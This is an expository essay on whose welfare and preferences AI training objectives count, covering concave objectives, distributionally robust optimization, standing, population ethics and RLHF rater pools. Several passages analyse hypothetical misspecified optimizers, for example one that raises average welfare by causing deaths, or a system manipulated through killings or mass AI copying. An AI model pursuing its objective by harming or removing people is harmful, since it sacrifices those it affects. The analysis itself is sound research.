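Suppose that 100 people share 100 units of resources and that nobody can fall below a welfare level of 0.01. The training objective omits Ann but includes Carl, who is ill and needs two units of resources for each unit of welfare. Everyone else needs one. The table compares the results of a linear training objective and a concave one (γ = 2), using average welfare and the equally distributed equivalent at γ = 2.

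| Training objective | Ann | Carl | Each of the other 98 | Linear evaluation | Concave evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.000 | 0.338 |
| Concave | 0.01 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 0.993 | 0.503 |

Changing the evaluating function changes the size of the loss but does not affect anyone's welfare. Training on the concave function raises Carl from the floor of 0.01 to 0.71, because under that function a small gain to someone at 0.01 counts 10,000 times as much as the same gain to someone at 1. Ann is also at 0.01, but the objective gives her zero weight, so a gain to her still counts for nothing. If the concave objective gave her full weight, the concave evaluation would rise from 0.503 to 0.992.

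### A very small weight and none at all

A person with a small positive weight is in a much better position than Ann, provided that the training objective is concave enough. Suppose the optimizer divides a fixed resource to maximize the sum of a_i x_i^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x_i is the amount person i receives and a_i is that person's weight. Giving person i slightly more raises the sum at the rate a_i x_i^(−γ). In the best division this rate must be the same for everyone, since otherwise the optimizer could do better by moving some of the resource to whoever has the higher rate. Calling the common rate c and solving for x_i gives

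x_i = (a_i/c)^(1/γ).

Each person therefore receives an amount proportional to a_i^(1/γ). The table shows what someone with a reduced weight receives, as a percentage of what someone with full weight receives.

| Weight | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of normal | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 40% | 79% |
| One millionth of normal | almost 0 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 6% | 50% |
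| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Engineers use the same formula to share network capacity. *A Fast Distributed Stateless Algorithm for α-Fair Packing Problems* (Marašević, Stein and Zussman, 2015) and *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) both require every weight to be positive. According to *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022), the weights correspond to bargaining powers when γ = 1.

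Giving the omitted person even 1% of the normal weight can prevent most of the loss. In the running example, the equivalent at γ = 2 is 0.505 when the others divide what the omitted person loses. If the training objective also uses γ = 2, that 1% weight raises the person to 0.10 and the equivalent to 0.926, while each of the others loses only about 0.1%.

The floor reduces the difference between a tiny weight and no weight. At γ = 2, someone with less than about one ten-thousandth of the normal weight would otherwise receive less than 0.01, so they end up at the floor, like an omitted person. At γ = 5, one ten-thousandth of the normal weight would give them 16% of a normal allocation.

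A designer who knows that a group has some weight in the objective, but not how much, can protect the group by raising γ. The weight might come from a few ratings among millions, or from the mild concern that included people feel for someone outside the objective. If the weight is zero, raising γ does not protect the group, and the designer has to add a term to the objective that depends on how its members fare.

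Raising γ can also backfire if the system misjudges someone's welfare. If it gives Ann full weight but overestimates her welfare by a factor of 100, then by the same derivation she receives a normal allocation at γ = 1, but only 10% of one at γ = 2 and 2.5% at γ = 5. A strongly concave objective gives priority to people who seem badly off, and the error makes Ann seem very well off.

### Groups without labels

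Developers usually train a machine learning model to minimize its average loss, where loss measures the error on each example, so each group's weight equals its share of the examples. Applying a concave function to the groups' average losses would require knowing who belongs to which group. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that this information is often missing because European data protection law restricts its collection and people may not want to share it.

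One option is to use whatever labels exist and minimize the highest average loss among the labelled groups, but this can harm everyone else. Suppose a model must output a single number, and each person's loss is the distance between that number and their own. A labelled group with 60% of the people is at 0, another labelled group with 10% is at 10, and the remaining 30% have no label and are at −1. Minimizing the average loss over everyone gives an output of 0 and a loss of 1 for the unlabelled group. Minimizing the higher of the two labelled groups' losses gives an output of 5 and a loss of 6 for the unlabelled group. The objective meant to be fairer reduces the unlabelled group's weight from 30% to zero.

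Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that any population divided into groups contains at least one group whose omission from worst-group training has one of two results. Either average-loss training was already optimal for the remaining groups, or some optimal model for those groups does worse on the omitted group than average-loss training would. The result doesn't imply that every omitted group is harmed.

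Labels that are merely unreliable cause a more limited problem. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, consider fairness rules about rates, such as the share of each group that receives a loan. If at most 10% of a group's members have the wrong label and the group's recorded size is right, a model that satisfies such a rule for the recorded group can violate it for the true group by at most 10 percentage points.

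Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) needs no group labels. It minimizes the highest average loss that any reweighting of the data within a set limit could produce, rather than the average loss on the original data. In the simplest version, each example can count up to 1/α times as much as normal. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, the worst reweighting puts all the weight on the 100 examples with the highest losses, so the training objective is their average loss.

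The DRO objective is the average loss of the 100 examples with the highest loss, so no subgroup of 100 or more can have a higher average loss. If a group of 100 people has a loss of 0.8 and the other 900 have a loss of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.17, while the DRO objective is 0.8. Training can then lower the objective only by lowering the small group's loss.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used a smoother version that limits the chi-squared distance between the original and the reweighted data. To cover every group with a share of at least α, they set the limit at (1/α − 1)², which is 81 for groups of 10% and 9,801 for groups of 1%. In training, their method sets losses below a threshold to zero and squares the amount by which the others exceed it. If welfare is minus the loss, this amounts to a concave function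 of welfare that becomes flat once someone is doing well enough.

Distributionally robust optimization multiplies existing weights, so it can give more weight to any group in the data but none to people who are absent. Under Hashimoto and colleagues' definition of distance, a distribution containing people whom the original data could never include is infinitely far from the original, so any finite limit on distance excludes it.

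The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful, because it covers every sufficiently large set of people, including sets nobody would recognize as a group. If a model gets 120 of 1,000 decisions wrong and each error counts as a loss of 1, the worst tenth consists entirely of errors. The bound on every group's error rate is then 100%, which rules nothing out. Wang, Yin and colleagues warn that the "least advantaged" in a classification task may be mostly misclassified cases rather than a disadvantaged community.

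### The shrinking minority

A group's share of the training data can fall over time because the model serves that group badly. In Hashimoto and colleagues' analysis, people who get worse results are more likely to stop using a service, and developers retrain the model on data from those who stay. The group that loses more users then has less weight in the next round, which makes its results worse. Suppose that each of two groups gains 1,000 new users a round, and that the fraction of each group that leaves equals the model's error rate for that group. With error rates of 10% and 50%, the groups settle at 10,000 and 2,000 users, so the badly served group's share of the data falls to a sixth despite equal sign-ups.

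The process can start from a fair position. If half the users are at −1 and half at 1, an estimate of 0 serves both groups equally well. But when the loss is the distance from the estimate, a single extra user at −1 moves the best estimate all the way to −1. In one of their simulations, two groups of equal size began with similar, high accuracy. Under average-loss training, small random differences grew until one group's accuracy fell sharply, which happened after about 300 rounds on most runs. DRO kept that group's accuracy at about 80%, and achieved 75% for a group that made up 1% of the data.

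They also trained text autocomplete systems on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, drawn from a corpus of 366,361 tweets. A thousand Mechanical Turk participants each used one system to type ten tweets in one of the two dialects, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. For tweets in African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who said they would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English.

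This is good evidence that DRO can improve a minority's experience with little harm to the majority, but weaker evidence about the loop. The researchers used the survey answers to simulate users leaving. They also assigned each participant a dialect, so many may have been copying one they didn't speak.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that DRO can keep every group above a chosen share α if its losses stay low enough, but the proof assumes that each group's share of new arrivals is also above α. They note that no algorithm can control a group's loss if that group's share approaches zero.

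*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how a group can disappear completely. In its model, a recommender predicts whether each visitor prefers popular or niche content. People visit more often after a correct prediction and less often after a wrong one, but their habits change much more slowly than the recommender learns. If the two classes have similar features and the majority's share of users exceeds a threshold, p*, the niche class becomes less and less active. A further condition determines whether its activity falls to zero.

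The threshold is lower when the classes are harder to tell apart. If they are equally active, p* is about 67% when the overlap between their average features is half the niche class's own squared average, and about 53% when it is 90% of it, with both quantities measured on the model's scale. If the overlap is zero or negative, both classes stay. At least one class always stays in this model, because the recommender always learns to serve at least one of them.

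A class's activity grows at a rate proportional to its current activity, so a class at zero stays there even if the recommender could now serve it well. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, groups never reach zero because new members keep arriving regardless of how good the service is. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on whether outsiders hear that a service works badly for people like them. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), for example, low admission rates discourage later members of a group from applying.

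Shashidhar and colleagues fitted their model to about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Niche listeners left disproportionately often, as the model predicts, though this alone doesn't rule out other reasons. Balancing the recommender's accuracy between the classes reduced the effect in their experiments. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) suggests giving the less active group more exposure than its current activity justifies, and accepting lower short-term engagement so that its members come back.

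The same loop could affect language models. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, acknowledges that a deployed model changes who uses it, what they ask and who rates its answers, but the paper's analysis assumes a fixed population.

### Outliers

Hashimoto and colleagues left open an important problem with DRO. Like individual maximin, it gives a mislabelled record the same priority as a neglected person. If 100 of 1,000 records are wrong and α = 0.1, the DRO objective may consist mostly of the loss on those records, and training will then fit them at the expense of real people.

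This happens with ordinary data as well as in contrived cases. *Contextures* (2025) reports that on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, outliers made two DRO methods less accurate than average-loss training, even for the worst-served group. Gourabathina and colleagues found mixed results across seven benchmarks. The table gives the percent accuracy for the worst-served group when the methods had no group labels for training or tuning. The DRO column shows the version that minimizes the average loss of the worst-served fraction.

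| Benchmark | Average-loss training | DRO | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE (heart patients) | 93.3 | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | 72.1 | 38.3 | 78.2 |
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 69.1 | 75.5 | 90.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 57.6 | 60.2 | 82.8 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 63.2 | 62.9 | 71.6 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 66.4 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7 | 50.2 | 75.3 |

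DRO clearly helped on three benchmarks but made results much worse on MIMIC-IV and MultiNLI. MARLA, Gourabathina and colleagues' method, did better than both alternatives on all seven benchmarks. It starts from a model trained on average loss, finds the few directions in the model's internal representation along which errors concentrate, and makes a small correction along them. It also limits how much weight any single example can have. However, MARLA can correct only failures that appear in the data it adapts to, and wrong labels can still distort its corrections.

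*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) presents the first efficient algorithm with a proven guarantee for DRO on corrupted data. If an adversary replaces a fraction ε of the examples, the error is at most proportional to √ε, so four times as much corruption doubles the bound. The result covers a class of fairly simple models.

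It also uses a different kind of DRO, which limits how far examples can move rather than how much their weights can change. That might protect an absent person who closely resembles someone in the data. But a small, unusual group could fall outside the limit even if it is in the data, so the method doesn't generally guarantee protection for every group above a certain size.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) combines DRO with trimming. For ordinary losses, the method discards a chosen fraction of the examples with the highest losses, then minimizes the average loss of the worst-served part of the rest. It is designed for models that predict how long patients will survive, and on two medical datasets it substantially improved results for the worst-served group.

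Trimming the worst 5% of 1,000 examples could remove all 30 members of a badly served group, giving zero weight to people DRO was meant to protect. To prevent this, a developer would have to look at the discarded records or find out more about where they came from.

### What a small share can achieve

If developers know which groups to protect and collect enough data, even a very small group can get a strong guarantee. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, present a method that learns from one comparison per user and can give different answers to different groups, which may overlap. For every group listed in advance, it guarantees a certain fraction of the average welfare the group would get under its best single policy, apart from an error that shrinks as data accumulate.

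A test of the new method used people's ratings of four coffees. The best single policy for the worst-served group gave its members 1.08 times as much welfare as the new method did, on average. For a standard method that treats everyone alike, the ratio was 1.28.

The number of comparisons needed for a given error is inversely proportional to the group's share of users. To get about 1,000 comparisons from a group, developers need 10,000 users if its share is 10%, 100,000 if it is 1% and 10 million if it is 0.01%. If nobody from the group uses the system, developers get no comparisons from the group, however many users they have.

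## Who ought to be counted

Developers who collect no comparisons from a group have made a mistake only if its members ought to count. The utilitarian sum, the prioritarian functions and maximin don't determine who ought to count, because each can be applied equally well to a company's shareholders, a country's citizens or every animal that can feel pain.

### The choice that comes first

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, considers proposals for AI systems that follow the combined values of society. Anyone who builds such a system has to choose whose values to include (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Social welfare functions address only aggregation. Baum writes about people's ethical views rather than their welfare, but he points out that a utilitarian faces much the same choice about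 standing, such as whether to count the welfare of future generations.

Baum argues that someone has to decide who has standing even when designers would rather leave ethics to society and let the system work out what people want, because the system has to consult somebody before it can learn anything. Similarly, people can vote to extend the vote, but someone has to decide who takes part in the first ballot. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

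Designers can also choose who counts without noticing. In another of Baum's examples, a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its occupants. Driving fast saves them time but causes more pollution, and one study found that a car's programming could change its energy efficiency per mile by 13%. Only the occupants have standing, although nobody set out to exclude the other people who breathe the air.

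Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares several things a system could follow, including instructions, preferences, interests and values. For each of them, someone still has to decide whose to follow. Gabriel cites Baum's three choices and concludes that social choice procedures seem unable to settle them. Rawls's veil of ignorance doesn't settle who should be counted either. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil might want AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. If only a rich country's citizens are counted, that principle favours the poorest of them, but if everyone is counted, it favours the world's poorest people, most of whom live elsewhere.

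Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who haven't agreed to them. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarization, and leaves it running. The system already does what its operator wants, so better direct alignment wouldn't help the people it harms, who need a weight above zero in the objective.

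"Society" can mean a company, a country or the whole world. A company's AI system may serve its workers, shareholders and suppliers well while taking customers from a rival. Korinek and Balwit would call it aligned at the company level, and at the country level too if national norms allow such competition. They warn that larger groups agree on less, so a system that acts only on widely shared preferences gets less guidance as the group grows. A social welfare function avoids this problem because it ranks outcomes even when people disagree about them, but someone has to choose the function, and people may disagree about that too.

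### Standing in cost-benefit analysis

Economists discussed standing, or who ought to be counted, long before AI designers did. Cost-benefit analysis adds up a project's gains and losses, usually in money. Whittington and MacRae (1986) complained in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* that analysts paid too little attention to whose gains and losses they were adding. Their paper lists foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals as difficult cases.

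They also identified four ways to have standing. People can take part in the decision, have their preferences counted, have their welfare counted if they cannot express preferences, or have representatives whom they did not choose. A baby cannot vote or fill in a survey, but an analyst can still count the baby's welfare. An objective can therefore include people without a vote, and it can omit voters if it ignores the result of the vote.

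*A cross-border perspective on 'standing' in cost-benefit analysis* (Dobes) says the orthodox view gives standing to the whole of a society, or at least to its legal citizens. The reason seems to be that benefits should count only for the people whose taxes pay for the project. This is a poor reason for ignoring harm. If smoke from a new power station drifts across a border, it harms the people who breathe it, whether or not they pay tax to the government that built the station. Children also pay little tax, and few analysts would leave them out.

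Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, tries to resolve particular cases by appealing to the basic value assumptions behind the method. Zerbe (1991), in *Comment*, replies that the question of standing is the same as the question of rights. On this view, a thief's gain need not offset the victim's loss, because the thief has no right to the stolen goods, but the thief's health can still count. However, existing rights reflect earlier decisions about who mattered. An analyst who relied on them in a country that allowed slavery would have given enslaved people no standing, even though their lack of rights was what needed criticism.

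Whittington and MacRae accept that some of these problems have no solution, but want analysts to address them explicitly. Similarly, a developer could at least write down whom a training objective covers and whom it affects.

### The democratic boundary problem

Political philosophers ask a similar question about voting. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* gives the example of a treaty on Northern Ireland's future, which could go to the voters of Northern Ireland alone, to the whole United Kingdom, or to the Irish Republic as well. A unionist and a nationalist may both be committed democrats and still disagree about which electorate is legitimate. They could hold a referendum on who should vote, but would first have to decide who could vote in that referendum, and so on without end. Frederick Whelan and Robert Dahl concluded that democratic theory cannot solve the problem.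 Arrhenius is less pessimistic, partly because democracy can be an ideal for judging institutions as well as a method of making decisions.

One popular answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of its appeal to its simplicity. But Angell and Huseby (2020) point out that anyone who adopts it has to specify whether it includes people whose interests are actually, probably or only possibly affected.

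Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that giving a vote only to the people a decision actually affects cannot work, because whom it affects depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. To avoid this circularity, one has to include everyone whom any available option might affect, which for many decisions means nearly everyone in the world. In a later paper, *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin maintains that in an ideal world there need be no limit on who gets the vote.

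The main objection is that a principle that includes nearly everyone draws no boundary. It may also give equal votes to people with very unequal stakes. Suppose a dam would take one unit of welfare from each of 1,000 villagers and give each of a billion other people a ten-millionth of a unit. The billion would easily outvote the villagers. Under a utilitarian sum, however, the losses total 1,000 units and the gains 100, so the dam shouldn't go ahead.

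Goodin's broad answer therefore works better for welfare than for votes. Including an unaffected person by mistake changes nothing under the sum and the prioritarian functions. Under maximin, however, an unaffected person who is very badly off can hide someone else's loss.

A rival principle gives a say only to people who are subject to a decision, such as those who must obey a law. Foreigners who breathe the power station's smoke would have a say under the all-affected principle but not under this one. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) concludes that neither principle fits every case.

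### People and animals who cannot take part

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and most democracies don't let them vote. Baum thinks leaving children out might not matter greatly if their parents have standing, since parents usually care about their children's interests. Anyone left out is protected in the same way, to the extent that people who are counted care about them, but this protection fails a child whose parents are neglectful or dead. An objective can count children's welfare directly without giving them a vote.

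Future people have weaker protection. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, whose estimates of the discount rate ranged from −6%, at which future gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which they count for nothing. Even a rate of 3% a year reduces the weight of a harm to about 5% if it occurs a century from now, and to 0.3% if it occurs in two centuries. Gabriel also expects present people's concern to fade for more distant generations, and prefers to base future people's claims on their own value.

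Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle doesn't require us to include them. One argument for this is that policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different policies may lead to entirely different people. A policy that leaves those people badly off may then make nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. But this shows at most that nobody can complain of having been made worse off. We can still judge that a world in which people live at 0.01 is worse than one in which different people live at 1, and both the sum and maximin rank them that way when the populations are the same size.

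Animals raise the question of which beings have welfare at all. Baum notes that some research suggests crayfish are sentient and that the evidence about fish is inconclusive. The stakes are already large on farms, since robots manage livestock in some places. If the robots learn only from farm managers, they may treat animals more harshly than a human worker with some sympathy would. If they also learn from the animals' behaviour, they may find ways to reduce suffering at little cost, although some of those changes could reduce the supply of meat and eggs.

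### The disappearing person

If an evaluation counts only the people alive when it takes place, a death can raise measured welfare without improving anyone's life. In the population of 100, the neglected person is at 0.01 and the other 99 are at 1. If the neglected person dies, the average rises from 0.9901 to 1, the equally distributed equivalent at γ = 2 from 0.503 to 1, and the minimum from 0.01 to 1, so the entire loss disappears from all three measures.

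An optimizer that maximizes the average welfare of living people can raise its score by causing the deaths of people below the average. Suppose three people have welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3. If the first dies, the average rises from 2 to 2.5, and if the second also dies, it rises to 3. If these deaths don't lower the survivor's welfare, the average is highest when only the best-off person is left. Maximin over living people has the same result.

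Using total scores instead of averages doesn't reliably help. Under the sum, the neglected person's death counts as a very small loss, lowering the total from 99.01 to 99. If that person had been at −1, the death would count as a gain. At γ = 2, where each person contributes −1/w, the death raises the total from −199 to −99. Removing any of the others raises it further, and an empty world gets the highest possible score, zero. When outcomes contain different numbers of people, even adding a constant to g can change the ranking.

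The evaluator therefore has to fix the population before comparing options and use the same one for all of them. The dead person is then still counted, with a number for how well their whole life went. If dying made their life worse, that number is now below 0.01 and every score falls. If it made no difference, the scores stay the same. Either way, the optimizer can't improve the result by removing people who are doing badly.

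*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes the corresponding problem for systems that follow people's values. Suppose one country builds a powerful AI system that gives standing to everyone currently alive. A second country, which has invested in weapons instead, kills the first country's population, and the system now follows the attackers' values. A rule that gives standing only to the living provides no objection to the killing. Designers would have to find the objection in the law or in an ethical theory that doesn't depend on adding up the survivors' values.

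Fixing the population on a certain date removes the incentive to kill people after that date, but leaves the results of earlier killings in place. Baum gives the example of the genocide of Indigenous peoples, who would probably make up a much larger share of the world's population without it. They also tend to place more value on nature and future generations, so a system that gives equal weight to everyone alive today probably gives those values less weight than they would have had without the genocide.

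A milder version of the trap occurs when people leave rather than die. In the earlier example, two groups signed up in equal numbers, but the group with a 50% error rate shrank to a fifth of the size of the group with a 10% error rate. The average error rate is 30% across everyone who signed up but only 17% among current users, which makes the service look better because the people it failed are no longer counted.

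### When the outcome decides who exists

A fixed list works for people who already exist, but many decisions affect who will be born. Different outcomes then contain different people, and each way of extending the evaluation to these cases has a drawback.

If the evaluator uses the total, 10,001 people at 0.01 are better than 100 people at 1, by 100.01 to 100. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. If the evaluator uses the average, adding someone at 0.5 to 100 people at 1 makes the outcome worse, even though the new person has a life worth living and nobody else loses anything. Adding someone at −0.5 to 100 people at −1 also raises the average, so it counts as an improvement even though the new person's life is worse than neutral.

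Counting only people who will exist whatever we choose avoids comparing populations of different sizes. But it would allow a planner to create people with terrible lives for a trivial benefit to those already here, as long as another option would have prevented their births.

Another approach is to subtract a fixed amount, called the critical level, for each person, so that an extra life raises the total only if its welfare is above that level. With a critical level of 0.1, the 100 people at 1 contribute 90 and the 10,001 people at 0.01 contribute about −900, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in this case. But adding someone at 0.05, whose life is worth living, then makes the outcome worse. The planner also still has to count people after they die, since otherwise removing someone at 0.01 would raise the total by 0.09. Philosophers have proved that no theory can satisfy every plausible-looking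 condition on such comparisons, so a designer has to decide which to give up.

Deciding who has standing can affect who comes to exist, and so whether anyone is left out. Baum imagines a superintelligent system that follows humanity's wishes, and suggests that most people may prefer staying human to becoming technologically enhanced "posthumans". If only present humans have standing, posthumans may never exist, in which case the decision leaves out nobody who does. Giving posthumans standing too would make their interest in existing a reason to create them.

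AI systems make the problem harder, because anyone who can copy software may be able to increase the number of beings with standing. Suppose 100 people are at 0.5 and a company creates 9,900 AI copies, each at 1. If the copies count equally, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.995 while the people are no better off. Under maximin, welfare stays at 0.5, because adding better-off beings doesn't raise the minimum. In a vote, the copies could control the result. Baum compares excluding them for that reason with apartheid, in which a white minority denied the vote to a black majority, but recognizes that including them might leave humans with almost no influence.

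### How costly mistakes about standing are

People who disagree about who counts may still agree about what to do, depending on how much priority they give to the worse off. Suppose a designer isn't sure whether hens count. In outcome X, 100 people are at 1 and a hen is at 0.01. In outcome Y, the people and the hen are all at 0.6. If the hen doesn't count, X is better under every rule, by 1 to 0.6. The table gives the equally distributed equivalents if the hen counts as much as a person.

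| Rule | Outcome X | Outcome Y | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0.990 | 0.6 | X |
| Square root | 0.982 | 0.6 | X |
| Logarithm | 0.955 | 0.6 | X |
| γ = 2 | 0.505 | 0.6 | Y |
| Maximin | 0.010 | 0.6 | Y |

Under the first three rules, the designer can choose X without deciding whether the hen should be counted. At γ = 2, the choice depends entirely on that decision. Wrongly excluding the hen loses 16% of the equivalent, and wrongly including it loses 40%. Under maximin, wrongly including it also loses 40%, but wrongly excluding it loses 98%.

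The hen might also be unable to reach 0.6. If the best possible life for a hen is 0.02, then under maximin no outcome that includes the hen can score above 0.02, and reaching even that level would justify large losses to all the people. Measuring each animal's welfare relative to the best life its species can have would avoid this. But a hen at its best would then count as equally well off as a human at their best, which is hard to believe if welfare levels are meant to be comparable.

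Under the sum, the loss from wrongly excluding a group is at most its share of total welfare, provided nobody's welfare is below zero. This limit is small for one hen among 100 people, but the hardest cases often involve very large groups. If a country with 1% of the world's people counts only its citizens, it leaves out the other 99%. Future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. So a utilitarian mainly needs to include groups with a large share of total welfare, while a follower of maximin needs to include anyone who might be the worst off.

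A designer who is unsure whether some beings count could give them a partial weight, such as the probability that they count. With a concave objective, even a low weight provides considerable protection. At γ = 2, a being with 1% of the normal weight receives 10% of a normal allocation. But if there are 1,000 such beings for each person, together they receive 100 units of resources for every unit that the person receives, even though the designer thinks it 99% likely that they don't count.

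Including someone's preferences can be riskier than including their welfare. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines an AI system that rescales each person's utility function to have the same variance, then maximizes the sum. If Bob favours one of n possible outcomes and is indifferent between the rest, rescaling makes the gap between his favourite and the others about √n. For someone whose utilities are spread evenly between best and worst, the whole range after rescaling is only about 3.5. Once there are about 10^21 possible outcomes, the system would therefore choose Bob's favourite even if eight billion such people all considered it the worst. A powerful AI system deciding how to arrange the world would have far more outcomes to choose from.

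The same post describes a bargaining version, in which people's delegates negotiate knowing that a randomly chosen delegate will choose the outcome if talks fail. Bill wants everyone else to suffer. The worse the outcome his delegate would choose, the more the other delegates will concede to avoid it, so the procedure rewards Bill for his cruelty.

A designer can prevent this without excluding Bob or Bill. Bob's influence comes from the rescaling, so he would lose it if the system used a measure of welfare fixed on independent grounds. Bill's influence comes from his wish to harm others. The designer can disregard that wish, as an analyst can disregard a thief's gain, and still give Bill's own welfare full weight.

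## Whose preferences AI training counts

At several stages, developers who train language models on human feedback decide whose preferences count, usually while trying to solve some other problem, and they can leave people out at each one. They recruit raters, show them prompts with two or more candidate responses, and record which response each rater prefers. They pool these preferences to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Many developers also write principles for the raters or the model to follow.

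### Recruits, labels and prompts

Rater pools are small. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three public datasets. HH, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, has 115 raters. PRISM, whose creators wanted a diverse group, has 1,500. Community Alignment, the paper's own dataset, has 3,603.

Even a random pool of raters can miss a small group. A random pool of n people has probability (1 − s)^n of including no one from a group that makes up a share s of the population. A pool of 40 has a 67% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the population, and a pool of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing one that makes up 0.1%. For a 95% chance of including at least one member, developers would need about 300 raters for the 1% group and 3,000 for the 0.1% group.

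| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons not in English | Chance of missing a 1% group | Chance of missing a 0.1% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 0% | 31% | 89% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 1% | almost 0 | 22% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 66% | almost 0 | 3% |

The last two columns show what would happen if the raters were random draws from the population. In practice, developers often use whoever is convenient to recruit, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026). Sana and colleagues tried to assemble a panel from PRISM that resembled US adults in seven respects, including age, education and religion, with each category within a tenth of its true share. The largest panel that met these quotas had 145 members, about a tenth of PRISM's raters. Few datasets record who the raters were, so for most of them nobody outside the company could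 try this.

Being in the pool doesn't guarantee a rater much influence. Under ordinary pooling, a rater who labels 1,000 comparisons counts ten times as much as one who labels 100, and a rater whose comparisons are all unusable counts for nothing. Developers also screen raters. Coyne (2026) reports in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that when OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.

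Some screening is sensible, because people often answer questions without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked in two datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. Removing the least consistent ones reversed the majority's verdict about harm on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, whereas random noise would mostly have cancelled out. A routine decision about data quality can therefore change whose view prevails, though the result doesn't establish which verdicts were right.

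Raters can also choose only among the responses they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the language model that supplies the candidates never writes the religious reply, raters can't record a preference for it, however many comparisons they label. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model produced four responses to an everyday prompt, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across 21 models. None of the four training methods they tried on this kind of data could reliably move a model towards traditional values. When they asked one model for four responses representing diverse values, the share of sets that included traditional values rose to 60%, and the methods that retrain the model began to work.

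The choice of prompts can also leave people out. If nobody asks about a crop disease that affects one region's farmers, the labels contain nothing about what those farmers need, and the reward model has to extrapolate from other questions.

### Borda scores

Reward models are usually based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater prefers response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)). Here r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises from 0 to 1 as t increases. The same function r is used for every rater, so when raters disagree, no r fits them all, and training finds the one that best fits their pooled labels.

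Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the social welfare function in reward model training is Borda count. With unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score, the best fit ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

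At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate must equal its actual win rate, since otherwise raising or lowering its reward would improve the fit. Predicted win rate rises with reward, so responses that win more often must have higher rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the reward model, produces the same ranking.

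Borda scores reflect how often people prefer a response but only partly how much they care. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally common types of people want summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 4 |

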